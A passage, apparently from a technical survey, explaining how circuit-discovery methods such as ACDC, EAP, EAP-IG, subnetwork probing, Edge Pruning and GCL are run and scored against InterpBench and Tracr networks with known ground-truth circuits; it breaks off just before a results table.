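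For each program, the researchers compiled a transformer with Tracr and used it as the algorithm in SIIT. It provided both the variables to swap and the correct outputs. The network to be trained had the same layers but up to four attention heads in each. The researchers assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP block to the MLP block in the same layer. They left the remaining components unaligned.

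The extra heads add components that a discovery method should exclude from the circuit. With four heads per layer, a network for `frac_prevs` has ten components, and only one head and one MLP block belong to the circuit. The number of possible edges rises from 23 in the compiled network to 110.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they reached 100% on validation data for both IIA and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps of unaligned components that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card. The 69 later networks reached at least 99.9% agreement on aligned swaps and at least 99.6% on unaligned ones. These figures are estimates. Anders and Garriga-Alonso report that the earlier code measured IIA on only one component per validation batch, and that they changed it to average over all the aligned components.

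The IOI network has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit simplifies the one Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small. It has three steps, which detect a repeated name, pass it on, and raise the logits of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues aligned each step with an entire layer, so researchers can check whether a method found the right layers, but not whether it found the right heads within them.

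The program-based networks have a more detailed ground-truth circuit, but it is reliable only down to the level of whole heads. SIIT swaps whole heads and MLP blocks rather than single edges, so it constrains edges only indirectly, through the components they connect. It also doesn't constrain whether a head does its work through its queries and keys or through its values, so a trained head may use a different route from the compiled program.

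Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to go beyond single-task networks by training several known circuits into one transformer, with more than one circuit running through the same MLP block. They hoped individual neurons would serve several tasks, as they often do in language models, but ran out of time to check.

### Checking that the trained networks use their circuits

To test whether the strictness loss was necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the weight of that loss set to zero, which reduces the method to plain IIT. They compared these networks with the SIIT networks and the original Tracr ones.

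The main measure was the node effect, which is how often the output is wrong after a single component is swapped. The same measure was used on GPT-2 small. For programs that output a number, an output counted as changed if it moved by at least 0.05. Components outside the circuit should have an effect near zero.

Components outside the circuit had effects close to zero in the Tracr and SIIT networks. In the IIT networks they often had large effects, even though these networks had also reached 100% IIA. The problem in the 3*x* + 2 example therefore occurs in practice, and IIT networks can't be trusted as ground truth for testing circuit-discovery methods.

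Gupta and colleagues also measured how far each swap moved the network's predicted probabilities. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the prediction was as wrong as if the network had received the source input. On the five tasks they plotted, this measure separated circuit components from the rest in the Tracr and SIIT networks, but not in the IIT networks.

The following table gives the node effects for some of the SIIT networks.

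| Task | Strictness weight | Effect inside the circuit | Largest effect outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Share of opening tokens minus closing ones | 0.4 | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Extract the unique tokens | 0.5 | 0.13 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.4 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Is each word's length odd or even? | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
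| Simplified IOI | 0.4 | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.001 |

The effects of components inside and outside the circuit are separated far better than in GPT-2 small, where they overlapped for the published IOI circuit. In 11 of the 16 main networks, swapping any component of the circuit changed the output every time. Only four of the 16 had a component outside the circuit with an effect of 0.01 or more, and the largest such effect was 0.09, in `frac_prevs`. That network's training had stopped at 100% strict agreement on the validation data, so a perfect score there doesn't rule out small effects from components outside the circuit.

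Low effects inside a circuit are not necessarily a fault. When a program extracts unique tokens, many swaps insert a value that leads to the same answer, so the output should not change. A stranger case is the network that copies its input, where one component of the circuit has an effect of 0.00, meaning that swapping it almost never changes the output. The answer key still lists that component, so a method that looks for components by swapping them one at a time would be marked wrong for leaving it out.

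These results are good evidence that SIIT achieved its training objective, but the check uses the same kind of intervention as the training. It also swaps only one component at a time, so it would miss the backup behaviour that worried Anders and Garriga-Alonso. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with mean and zero ablation, and the results with zero ablation were less clear-cut.

### Duplicates and failed programs

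Tan and colleagues looked at the collection more closely in 2026 because they wanted to train a graph neural network on some of the circuits and test it on others. The test would mean little if the same circuit appeared in both groups.

Of the 84 program-based networks, 48 were dropped because their circuits were identical to those of 8 networks that were kept. Another released network turned out to be defective. That leaves 35 networks, with at most 35 different circuits.

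The programs themselves probably explain most of the duplication. Judging by their descriptions, about 40 of the 59 programs from TracrBench transform each token without using the others, a much larger share than in TracrBench as a whole. Tracr can compile many of these into the same circuit, a single MLP block between the embedding and the output, with only the function inside the block differing. Eight of the 16 main programs also seem to treat each token separately, including the one that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, so the main evaluation may also cover fewer than 16 different circuits.

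Duplicates are still useful for measuring how much a method's score varies between networks with the same circuit, because their weights differ. But they distort averages, since a method that is good at finding a lone MLP block would score well on most of the collection even if it failed on every circuit that uses attention. Statistical tests that treat all 84 networks as independent would also overstate the certainty of the results. A fairer summary would average the scores within each circuit first, then across circuits.

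Tan and colleagues also grouped networks that were related but not identical. Two networks counted as related if, for example, their programs differed only in names and constants, or their circuits had the same shape and the same kinds of components. If one network was related to a second and the second to a third, all three went into the same group. The final set of 41 networks, 33 from InterpBench and 8 new ones, formed only 23 groups. The researchers acknowledge that their checks don't capture every way two cases can be related. Still, for testing how well a method works on substantially different circuits, InterpBench's effective size is closer to two dozen than to 86.

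Tan and colleagues produced the 8 new networks by applying the same SIIT procedure to 30 further programs from TracrBench. One program did not compile within their time limit, and 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. The remaining 8 networks behaved correctly, but as the AND network shows, that alone doesn't prove that they use the intended circuit.

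InterpBench contains only programs on which SIIT succeeded, so it is not an even sample of the programs that Tracr can compile. The failures suggest that there are many programs on which SIIT does not work, at least without further tuning, but it is hard to say how many. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the strictness weight for different programs and tried training runs of up to 3,000 passes through the data, and similar effort might have made SIIT work on some of the 21 failed programs. The large share of one-token programs in the collection would make sense if SIIT works best on short circuits, but neither group tested this directly.

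Some larger cases remained. The 16 networks that Tan and colleagues set aside for testing all come from different groups, and their median circuit has 18 edges. The largest network has seven layers and 1,520 possible edges, and the largest circuit has 66 edges. A comparison of discovery methods that covers more than single MLP blocks has to rely mainly on the few cases like these.

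## Running the discovery methods

Once we have a network whose correct circuit is known, we run the discovery methods on it and see which edges they return. Nearly all of them start from the network drawn as a graph, a set of paired clean and corrupted inputs, and a number that measures the behaviour. We write this number as a loss *L*, which rises as the network gets worse at the task. If the measure is a logit difference, *L* is its negative.

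A tiny network can show how the simpler methods work. Its components A, B and C each send one number straight to the output, so it has three edges. The output node doubles the sum of the three numbers, and a higher result is better, so

$$L = -2(a + b + c)$$

On the clean input, A, B and C send 4, 2 and 1, which gives a loss of −14. On the corrupted input they send 1, 1 and 0.8.

### Exhaustive activation patching

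The most direct method is to patch every edge in turn. After one corrupted run to store the activations and one clean run to record the loss, the researcher repeats the clean run once for each edge, with only that edge corrupted. The edge's score is the change in loss, averaged over the input pairs:

$$s(u \to v) = L(\text{clean run with } u \to v \text{ corrupted}) - L(\text{clean run})$$

In the example, corrupting A's edge gives a loss of −2(1 + 2 + 1) = −8, so the edge scores 6. B's edge scores 2 and C's scores 0.4. The researcher then keeps either the edges that score above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A threshold of 1 keeps A's and B's edges. Researchers often rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that an edge that makes the network worse at the task can also enter the circuit.

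This method needs one forward pass per edge, plus the two initial runs. That is easy for a small compiled network, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used the method only on a smaller four-layer transformer, because they considered GPT-2 small to require too much computation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used it on GPT-2 small, but not on models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues also point out a weakness that more computing power would not fix. Each edge is scored while all the others are intact, so a circuit assembled from these scores may be less accurate than one found by a search that considers edges together.

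### ACDC

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, is such a search. It starts with the full graph *G* and a working copy *H*, and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, it corrupts one incoming edge at a time and measures how much worse *H* becomes. It removes the edge for good if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

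and otherwise restores it. Here *H*<sub>new</sub> is *H* without the edge, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the subgraph's output probabilities are from those of the full network, and is zero when they are identical. Other losses can take its place.

A removed edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search, so ACDC tests later edges in a network that is already partly corrupted. In the example, with *L* as the loss and τ = 1, suppose ACDC starts with C's edge. Removing it raises the loss from −14 to −13.6. The increase of 0.4 is less than τ, so ACDC removes the edge permanently. Removing B's edge then raises the loss from −13.6 to −11.6, and removing A's raises it from −13.6 to −7.6. These increases of 2 and 6 match the patching scores, and both exceed τ, so ACDC keeps both edges.

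Testing edges in backward order removes unimportant branches completely. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so its incoming edges fail the test too. The edges into a single node can be tested in any order, though Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected the results.

The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. This still takes a lot of computation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, report 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code. On a simplified graph of GPT-2 small, one run by Conmy and colleagues with 50 IOI sentences took 8 minutes on a single A100 graphics card. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the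 edges sometimes took several hours.

Each run of ACDC returns one circuit for one threshold and does not rank the edges. To see how its accuracy varies with circuit size, the researcher has to repeat the whole search at many thresholds.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the patching scores at once. Syed and colleagues replace the separate run for each edge with a linear approximation, which multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the slope of the loss:

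$$s(u \to v) = \left(\text{out}_u^{\text{corrupted}} - \text{out}_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

The slope comes from the clean run. Since the input of *v* is a plain sum, the same small change in any term has the same effect on the loss, so a single gradient applies to every edge into *v*. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the nodes, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the network has. The researcher chooses the circuit size *k* and keeps the *k* edges with the highest absolute scores.

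In the example, the slope is −2 for every edge. A's edge scores (1 − 4) × (−2) = 6, B's scores 2 and C's scores 0.4, the same as with patching. All three methods agree because the loss is a straight-line function of each edge and no edge alters the effect of another. EAP's estimates would differ from the patching scores if the loss curved, and ACDC's measurements could also differ from them if the edges interacted.

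In real transformers the approximation can be poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in patching scores, and they estimated that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. They still found that EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC overall, and that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone. This combination also saves time because ACDC has fewer edges to test.

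EAP fails if the loss's slope is zero. This rules out KL divergence as the loss, because the unpatched network matches itself perfectly on the clean input. The divergence is therefore at its minimum, so its slope is zero and every edge scores zero. Squared error has the same problem on a compiled network if the outputs are already correct, because the error is then at its minimum and the scores carry little or no information about the circuit.

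Conmy and colleagues had earlier used almost the same product to score whole components. They adapted their method, the head importance score for pruning (HISP), from work on removing unneeded attention heads. HISP takes the absolute value for each input before averaging, so positive and negative effects on different inputs do not cancel.

### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, replaces the single slope with an average over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. If *z* and *z*′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, the score is

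$$s(u \to v) = \left(\text{out}_u^{\text{corrupted}} - \text{out}_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

where *m* is the number of steps. The last step is the clean input itself, so *m* = 1 gives ordinary EAP.

Suppose a component receives a number *a* and outputs the smaller of *a* and 1, and the loss is minus this output. The clean value of *a* is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching raises the loss from −1 to 0, so the true score is 1. At *a* = 3, the output is capped at 1 and the slope is zero, so EAP gives a score of 0. With five steps, EAP-IG measures the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2. Multiplying this by the change in *a*, −3, gives a score of 0.6, which is still too low but no longer zero. EAP-IG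 can also use KL divergence, because the slope is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

With *m* steps, the method takes *m* + 1 forward passes and *m* backward passes. Hanna and colleagues tried up to 50 steps on three tasks and found similarly faithful circuits with any number above two. They chose five to leave some margin. As with EAP, the researcher chooses how many edges to keep.

Several methods share the name EAP-IG or the idea behind it but average the slope over different things. Hanna and colleagues compare their version with one by Marks and colleagues, another from the code of Miller and colleagues, and a simple baseline.

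| Version | What changes from corrupted to clean | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | The token embeddings | *m* steps in total |
| Activation space | The outputs of one group of components at a time | *m* steps for each group |
| Partial activation space | The outputs of all components at once, each blended with its current value in that run | *m* steps in total |
| Clean-corrupted | Nothing in between; the slope is the average of its values on the two inputs | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |

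The activation-space version becomes slow in deep networks because only components computed in parallel can share a pass. A 12-layer transformer has about 25 groups of parallel components, so five steps for each group would take roughly 125 forward passes. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the activation-space version produced circuits about as faithful as those from their own version. Their version beat the partial one on every task except IOI, but it beat the clean-corrupted baseline on only one task, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the slope on the corrupted input.

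Seth and colleagues use the name EAP-IG for another formula, in which the receiving component's input moves along the path. Anyone who includes EAP-IG in a comparison therefore has to specify which version they ran.

The researcher also has to turn the scores into a connected circuit. The top *n* edges may include some that lead nowhere, or that come from a component with no clean input. Hanna and colleagues delete such components and their edges before testing a circuit. They also prefer greedy selection to taking the top *n* edges. The greedy method starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This gives every edge a route to the output, although some components may still lack a route from the input. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, deleting these components eliminated EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

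### Learning a mask over nodes or edges

Another family of methods finds the circuit by training. The network's weights stay frozen, and each node or edge gets a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, which determines how much of its clean activation gets through. Training adjusts the masks to keep the network's output the same while setting as many masks as possible to zero.

Subnetwork probing comes from Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, who used it to look for linguistic information, such as parts of speech, in pretrained models. Their masks covered individual weights. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuit discovery by masking whole components and replacing what the mask removes with corrupted activations:

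$$\text{out}_u \leftarrow z_u\, \text{out}_u + (1 - z_u)\, \text{out}_u^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Training then minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full network} \,\|\, \text{masked network}) + \lambda \times \text{expected number of non-zero masks}$$

The number of non-zero masks changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. The usual solution is to make each mask random during training. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

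$$z = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ 1.2\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \tfrac{u}{1-u} + \theta\right)\right) - 0.1\right)\right)$$

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is a function that squeezes any number into that same range, and β controls how sharp the choice is. Training adjusts θ. Stretching the range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then cutting off the ends means that many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. The network therefore practises with components fully present or fully absent. The probability that a mask is non-zero changes smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can lower it.

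After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The penalty weight λ affects the size of the circuit, but nobody knows beforehand how many components a given value will leave. Conmy and colleagues tried 32 values between 0.01 and 250.

A node mask treats all of a component's outgoing edges alike. The edge version of subnetwork probing, which Tan and colleagues include in their comparison, learns a separate mask for each edge. An edge's mask then serves as its score. In terms of the input of a component *v*, masking edges means

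$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \left( z_{uv}\, \text{out}_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, \text{out}_u^{\text{corrupted}} \right)$$

Bhaskar and colleagues use this formula in Edge Pruning, together with the same kind of random masks and the KL divergence. Their main change to the penalty is that the researcher sets a target *t* for the share of edges to remove. If *s* is the share that the masks currently remove, the penalty is

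$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Training updates the masks to lower the loss and λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty grows while the circuit misses its target sparsity. The target rises from zero during training. Runs usually end slightly below its final value, and Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting that value above 1, even though 1 already means removing every edge.

Small circuits were hard to reach by training edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node and multiplied it by the masks on that node's outgoing edges. Training can then remove many edges at once. After training, a cutoff such as 0.5 is applied to the masks to get the final list of edges.

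Each training step for a learned mask takes a forward and a backward pass through the masked network, and also needs the full network's clean output and corrupted activations. The number of passes does not grow directly with the number of edges, but memory use becomes a problem. Each component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted signals, so the program has to store the output of every earlier component separately instead of keeping a single shared residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues still ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B by splitting the work across several GPUs.

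Learned masks can also overfit their training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues guard against this by finding circuits on one set of examples and testing them on another, whereas earlier studies often used the same examples for both. Repeating a run with different random seeds is also sensible because the masks are random.

### Learning from circuits that are already known

All the methods described so far start from scratch on each new network. In graph circuit learning (GCL), Tan and colleagues instead train a graph neural network (a network that takes a graph as input) on transformers whose circuits are known. The trained network then predicts the circuits of transformers it has not seen.

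For each transformer, the input consists of its graph of components, their activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and the gradients from the clean run. The version that Tan and colleagues selected first converts this graph into a line graph. Every edge becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if one edge ends at the component where the other begins. Activations vary in size between transformers, so another step converts them to a common format. The graph neural network then passes information between connected edges, combines the results over token positions and input pairs, and gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. Training compares these scores with the ground-truth circuit, using a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions.

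The reason for using a graph is that edges can interact. Suppose that corrupting two edges changes the input of the same component by Δ₁ and Δ₂. Tan and colleagues show that, for small changes, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta_2$$

where *Q* describes how the loss curves as that component's input changes. In the three-edge network, *Q* is zero, and separate scores are enough. When *Q* is not zero, a score that considers each edge alone can miss part of its effect. This argument motivates the design but doesn't prove that the trained network uses such interactions. Tan and colleagues retrained it without any connections between edges, and its median score on the test cases fell only slightly, so most of its success seems to come from the features of individual edges.

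GCL is the only method here that needs a collection of transformers with known circuits to learn from. Tan and colleagues used 25 such transformers to train it and to choose between 46 configurations, and 16 more to test it. The other methods need a known circuit only for checking their results, so they can run on an ordinary language model, whose circuits aren't known. Once trained, GCL could also run on such a model, but it would apply patterns learned from small transformers built to follow short programs.

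Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network to produce edge masks from the transformer's weights that aim to preserve the transformer's output. It needs no known circuits but must be retrained for each transformer, so it is more like Edge Pruning than GCL.

The costs below are for one batch of input pairs.

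| Method | Passes through the transformer | Setting that controls circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive patching | 1 forward per edge, plus 2; for GPT-2 small, 32,493 | Score threshold or number of edges |
| ACDC | About the same, repeated for each threshold | Threshold τ |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Number of edges |
| EAP-IG in input space, 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | Number of edges |
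| Subnetwork probing | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step, plus the clean and corrupted runs | Penalty weight λ |
| Edge Pruning | As for subnetwork probing | Target share of edges to remove, *t* |
| GCL, once trained | 2 forward, 1 backward | Cutoff on the predicted score |

### Choosing the corrupted inputs

A comparison between methods is fair only if they are all given the same problem, which depends heavily on the corrupted inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of making these inputs. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted input is an ordinary sentence of the same length.

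The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. When GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise makes the MLP blocks around layer 16 look especially important, but this peak is far weaker with token replacement. In IOI, the two approaches identify different heads. With noise, one first-layer head appears to harm performance under two of the three metrics, although earlier evidence indicates that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely destroyed this head's usual attention pattern. They suspect noise pushes the network into states it never normally reaches, and recommend token replacement. Their experiments use denoising and the methods above use noising, but the concern about unnatural states applies to both.

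Token replacement still requires choosing the new tokens. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda replace the repeated name with the other name in the sentence, which reverses the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues replace it with a third name, so neither original name is favoured. Conmy and colleagues use sentences with three different names, which need not match those in the clean sentence. These corruptions remove different information, and an edge can receive a non-zero patching score only if its activation differs between the clean and corrupted inputs.

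Replacing tokens never changes the values carried by position-only edges in compiled networks such as `frac_prevs`, which is a practical problem for the discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues dealt with it by randomising the position embeddings in the corrupted runs. Without this step, they recovered none of the components that depend on position alone. For InterpBench networks, the natural corrupted input is another valid input for the same task, because SIIT enforced the circuit only when activations were swapped between such inputs.

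Seth and colleagues describe two methods that avoid this question because they need only clean inputs. One learns a mask with a penalty on the information it lets through, and the other splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the network. Comparing these with the methods above means comparing ways of removing information as well as ways of finding circuits.

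### Choosing the output metric

Zhang and Nanda also compare metrics. They recommend the logit difference over the probability of the correct answer, partly because probability can hide components that work against that answer. They rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no recovery from the corruption and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

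Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence. This only partly conflicts with Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, because the two concern different uses. Zhang and Nanda patch one component at a time and look at the sign and size of the effect. ACDC uses the metric to decide which edges to remove, and if a higher logit difference always counts as better, it will remove edges that reduce the network's performance. The resulting circuit can do the task better than the full network, which makes it an inaccurate account of how the network works. Conmy and colleagues found some IOI subgraphs with logit differences above 15, when the full network's was about 4. KL divergence penalises departures from the full network's output in either direction.

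EAP can't use KL divergence, so no single metric suits every method. If a comparison gives ACDC the KL divergence and EAP the logit difference, a gap between their results may come from the metric. For example, on the task of choosing a plausible end year for a war, switching ACDC from KL divergence to the task's own metric lowered its edge AUROC from 0.853 to 0.461. It is safer to run each method with every metric it can use and report all the results.

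### Nodes, edges and the three inputs of a head

Methods that return nodes and methods that return edges need a common format to be compared. Conmy and colleagues convert a set of nodes into edges by including every edge between two nodes in the set. This puts node methods at a disadvantage. In `frac_prevs`, the compiled program that calculates the share of "x" tokens so far, the true circuit has five edges. A node method that finds exactly the right MLP block and attention head would be scored as returning all ten edges between them, the embedding and the output, including five that are not in the true circuit. Converting edges to nodes avoids this penalty but discards the detail that edge methods provide. Reporting scores at both levels shows how much of the difference between methods comes from the conversion.

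The last choice is whether an attention head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if they do and 11,611 if they count as one. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923 in one experiment. The extra 432 edges amount to three for each of the 144 heads, which would be consistent with a graph that also includes links from the queries, keys and values to the head itself. Including these links can change a method's score even when its findings are the same.

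For a compiled network, testing each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately is stricter and more informative, because the program determines what each input carries. For an InterpBench network, there is a good case for combining them, since SIIT does not control which of the three a trained head uses. Tan and colleagues selected a GCL configuration trained on labels that combine them. Combining the inputs also requires a rule for merging their three scores. Adding signed scores could let a positive and a negative effect cancel, while taking the largest absolute value would keep the edge if any one of the three inputs matters.

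## Scoring recovered circuits against the answer key

Once a method has returned its circuit, the researcher compares it with the ground-truth circuit edge by edge. A true edge that the method kept is a true positive (TP), and a true edge that it left out is a false negative (FN). A false edge that it kept is a false positive (FP), and a false edge that it left out is a true negative (TN). Three ratios summarise the counts:

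$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true edges that the method returned. The false positive rate is the share of false edges that it returned. Precision is the share of returned edges that are true.

### One circuit, three scores

A network might have 262 possible edges, a common size in InterpBench, with 15 in its circuit and 247 outside it. If a method keeps 52 edges, including 14 of the 15 in the circuit, then the other 38 it keeps are false positives.

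- Recall is 14/15, or 0.93.
- The false positive rate is 38/247, or 0.15.
- Precision is 14/52, or 0.27.

Nearly three out of every four edges in the returned circuit don't belong there, even though the first two numbers look good. The false positive rate is still low because it is the 38 mistakes divided by the very large number of edges outside the true circuit. Almost every test of circuit discovery has this problem, because circuits are usually a small part of the network.

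Precision has to be interpreted alongside circuit size. The true circuit has 15 edges, so a method that returns 52 edges can have a precision of at most 15/52, or 0.29, and this method did about as well as that size allowed. The fairest single size for comparing methods is the true size of 15 edges. At that size, each false edge returned means one true edge missed, so precision and recall are equal.

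### Scoring a whole ranking

On an ordinary language model, nobody knows a circuit's true size, and most methods leave the researcher to choose one. Evaluations therefore often score a method at many sizes. The researcher starts with an empty circuit, lowers the cutoff until every edge is included, and plots recall against the false positive rate to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the AUROC. When the method ranks every edge, the edge AUROC is also the probability that a random true edge ranks above a random false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the method tends to rank false edges above true ones.

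A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable circuit. Suppose a method ranks 15 false edges first in the 262-edge network, then all 15 true ones, then the other 232 false ones. Each true edge ranks above 232 of the 247 false edges, so the AUROC is 0.94. But if the researcher keeps the top 15 edges as the circuit, all of them are false.

Average precision is more sensitive to mistakes at the top of the list. It takes the precision at each point where a true edge appears and averages the results:

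$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{k}{r_k}$$

Here *T* is the number of true edges and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the position of the *k*-th true edge in the ranking. In the example, the true edges occupy positions 16 to 30, and the average precision is 0.32. A random ranking would score about 0.06, roughly the share of true edges in the network. The chance level of average precision therefore varies between networks, while that of AUROC is always 0.5.

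AUROC and average precision both become erratic when the circuit is tiny. If only one of a network's 110 edges is in the true circuit, ranking that edge second gives an AUROC of 0.99 and an average precision of 0.5. Ranking it last gives an AUROC of 0, so the position of one edge can move the score across its whole range.

With ACDC and subnetwork probing, each run adds only one point to the curve. The area under the curve then depends partly on which settings the researcher tried and how they joined the points.

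### Perfect scores on compiled networks

Tracr produced the first networks with a true answer key. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two of them, and its score ranged from poor to perfect depending on the type of ablation. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two compiled programs. One, `xproportion`, calculates the share of "x" tokens so far, like `frac_prevs`, and compiles to two layers. The other reverses a list and compiles to three layers. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly, so its precision and recall were both 1.

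These results show that the methods can work, but they are weak evidence about which is better. ACDC and Edge Pruning both reached the maximum score, so any difference between them would be hidden. Two programs are also too few for a comparison, because one of two equally good methods would beat the other on both programs half the time by chance.

The false edges in a compiled network are also unusually easy to reject. Unused components always output zero, so any cutoff above zero removes their edges. In a trained network, false edges usually have small effects, and the method has to separate them from the weaker true edges.

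Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on the compiled and the SIIT-trained version of each task. Its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version for all but five tasks, so compiled networks are generally easier for ACDC. They are not always trivial, because ACDC scored higher on the trained version in those five tasks, and its score on the compiled version must therefore have been below 1. Testing on more than two Tracr programs would probably have shown the differences between the methods more clearly.

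### Five methods on 16 InterpBench networks

For their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks of InterpBench. They drew the curves by varying ACDC's threshold and the penalty weight of subnetwork probing, and used 10 steps for EAP-IG. They merged each head's queries, keys and values before scoring.

ACDC and both versions of subnetwork probing used L2 distance as the loss for numerical outputs and KL divergence for categorical outputs. EAP and EAP-IG used mean absolute error and cross-entropy, respectively. Some of the gap between the methods could therefore come from the difference in loss.

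Tan and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, list the spread of edge AUROC scores from the plot that Gupta and colleagues published:

| Method | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.441 | 0.839 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| EAP-IG | 0.412 | 0.766 | 0.910 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.314 | 0.764 | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.157 | 0.678 | 0.852 | 0.928 |
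| EAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.393 |

ACDC beat node-level subnetwork probing with a p-value of about 0.0004 and an effect size of 0.742, meaning that a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen node-probing score about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods, so this result supports InterpBench as a test. However, part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Gupta and colleagues converted nodes to edges as Conmy and colleagues did, which puts node methods at a disadvantage.

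The paper attributes its p-values to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 networks and an effect size of 0.742, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02. The reported value fits the paired Wilcoxon test, which compares the two methods on one network at a time. The paired test suits this design better, so the paper seems to have used the right test but given the wrong name.

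ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing is much weaker. The p-value was 0.028, and the effect size of 0.541 is barely above the 0.5 that two identical methods would get. Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests, for which a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. ACDC's result against node-level probing meets this threshold, but the one against edge-level probing does not.

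The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Gupta and colleagues conclude from this that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the test can't establish that, because with only 16 networks it could easily miss a moderate difference.

The 16 networks also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The median circuit among them has one edge as counted by InterpBench's evaluator, according to the earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues. More than half of the networks therefore test only whether a method can find a single edge.

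Every method except EAP beat ACDC on the network that checks whether a word's length is odd or even. Gupta and colleagues left explaining this result to future work.

Plain EAP did far worse than the other four methods. Its median AUROC was 0.000, and the p-value was below 0.001 in each comparison.

### The 2026 rerun

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods in 2026, along with their own method, GCL, and their adaptation of PGExplainer. Their 16 test networks, 15 of them from InterpBench, were more varied than those in the first comparison, and most had larger circuits.

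The table gives their results. The AUROC columns cover all score thresholds. In the last two columns, each circuit can have no more edges than the true one.

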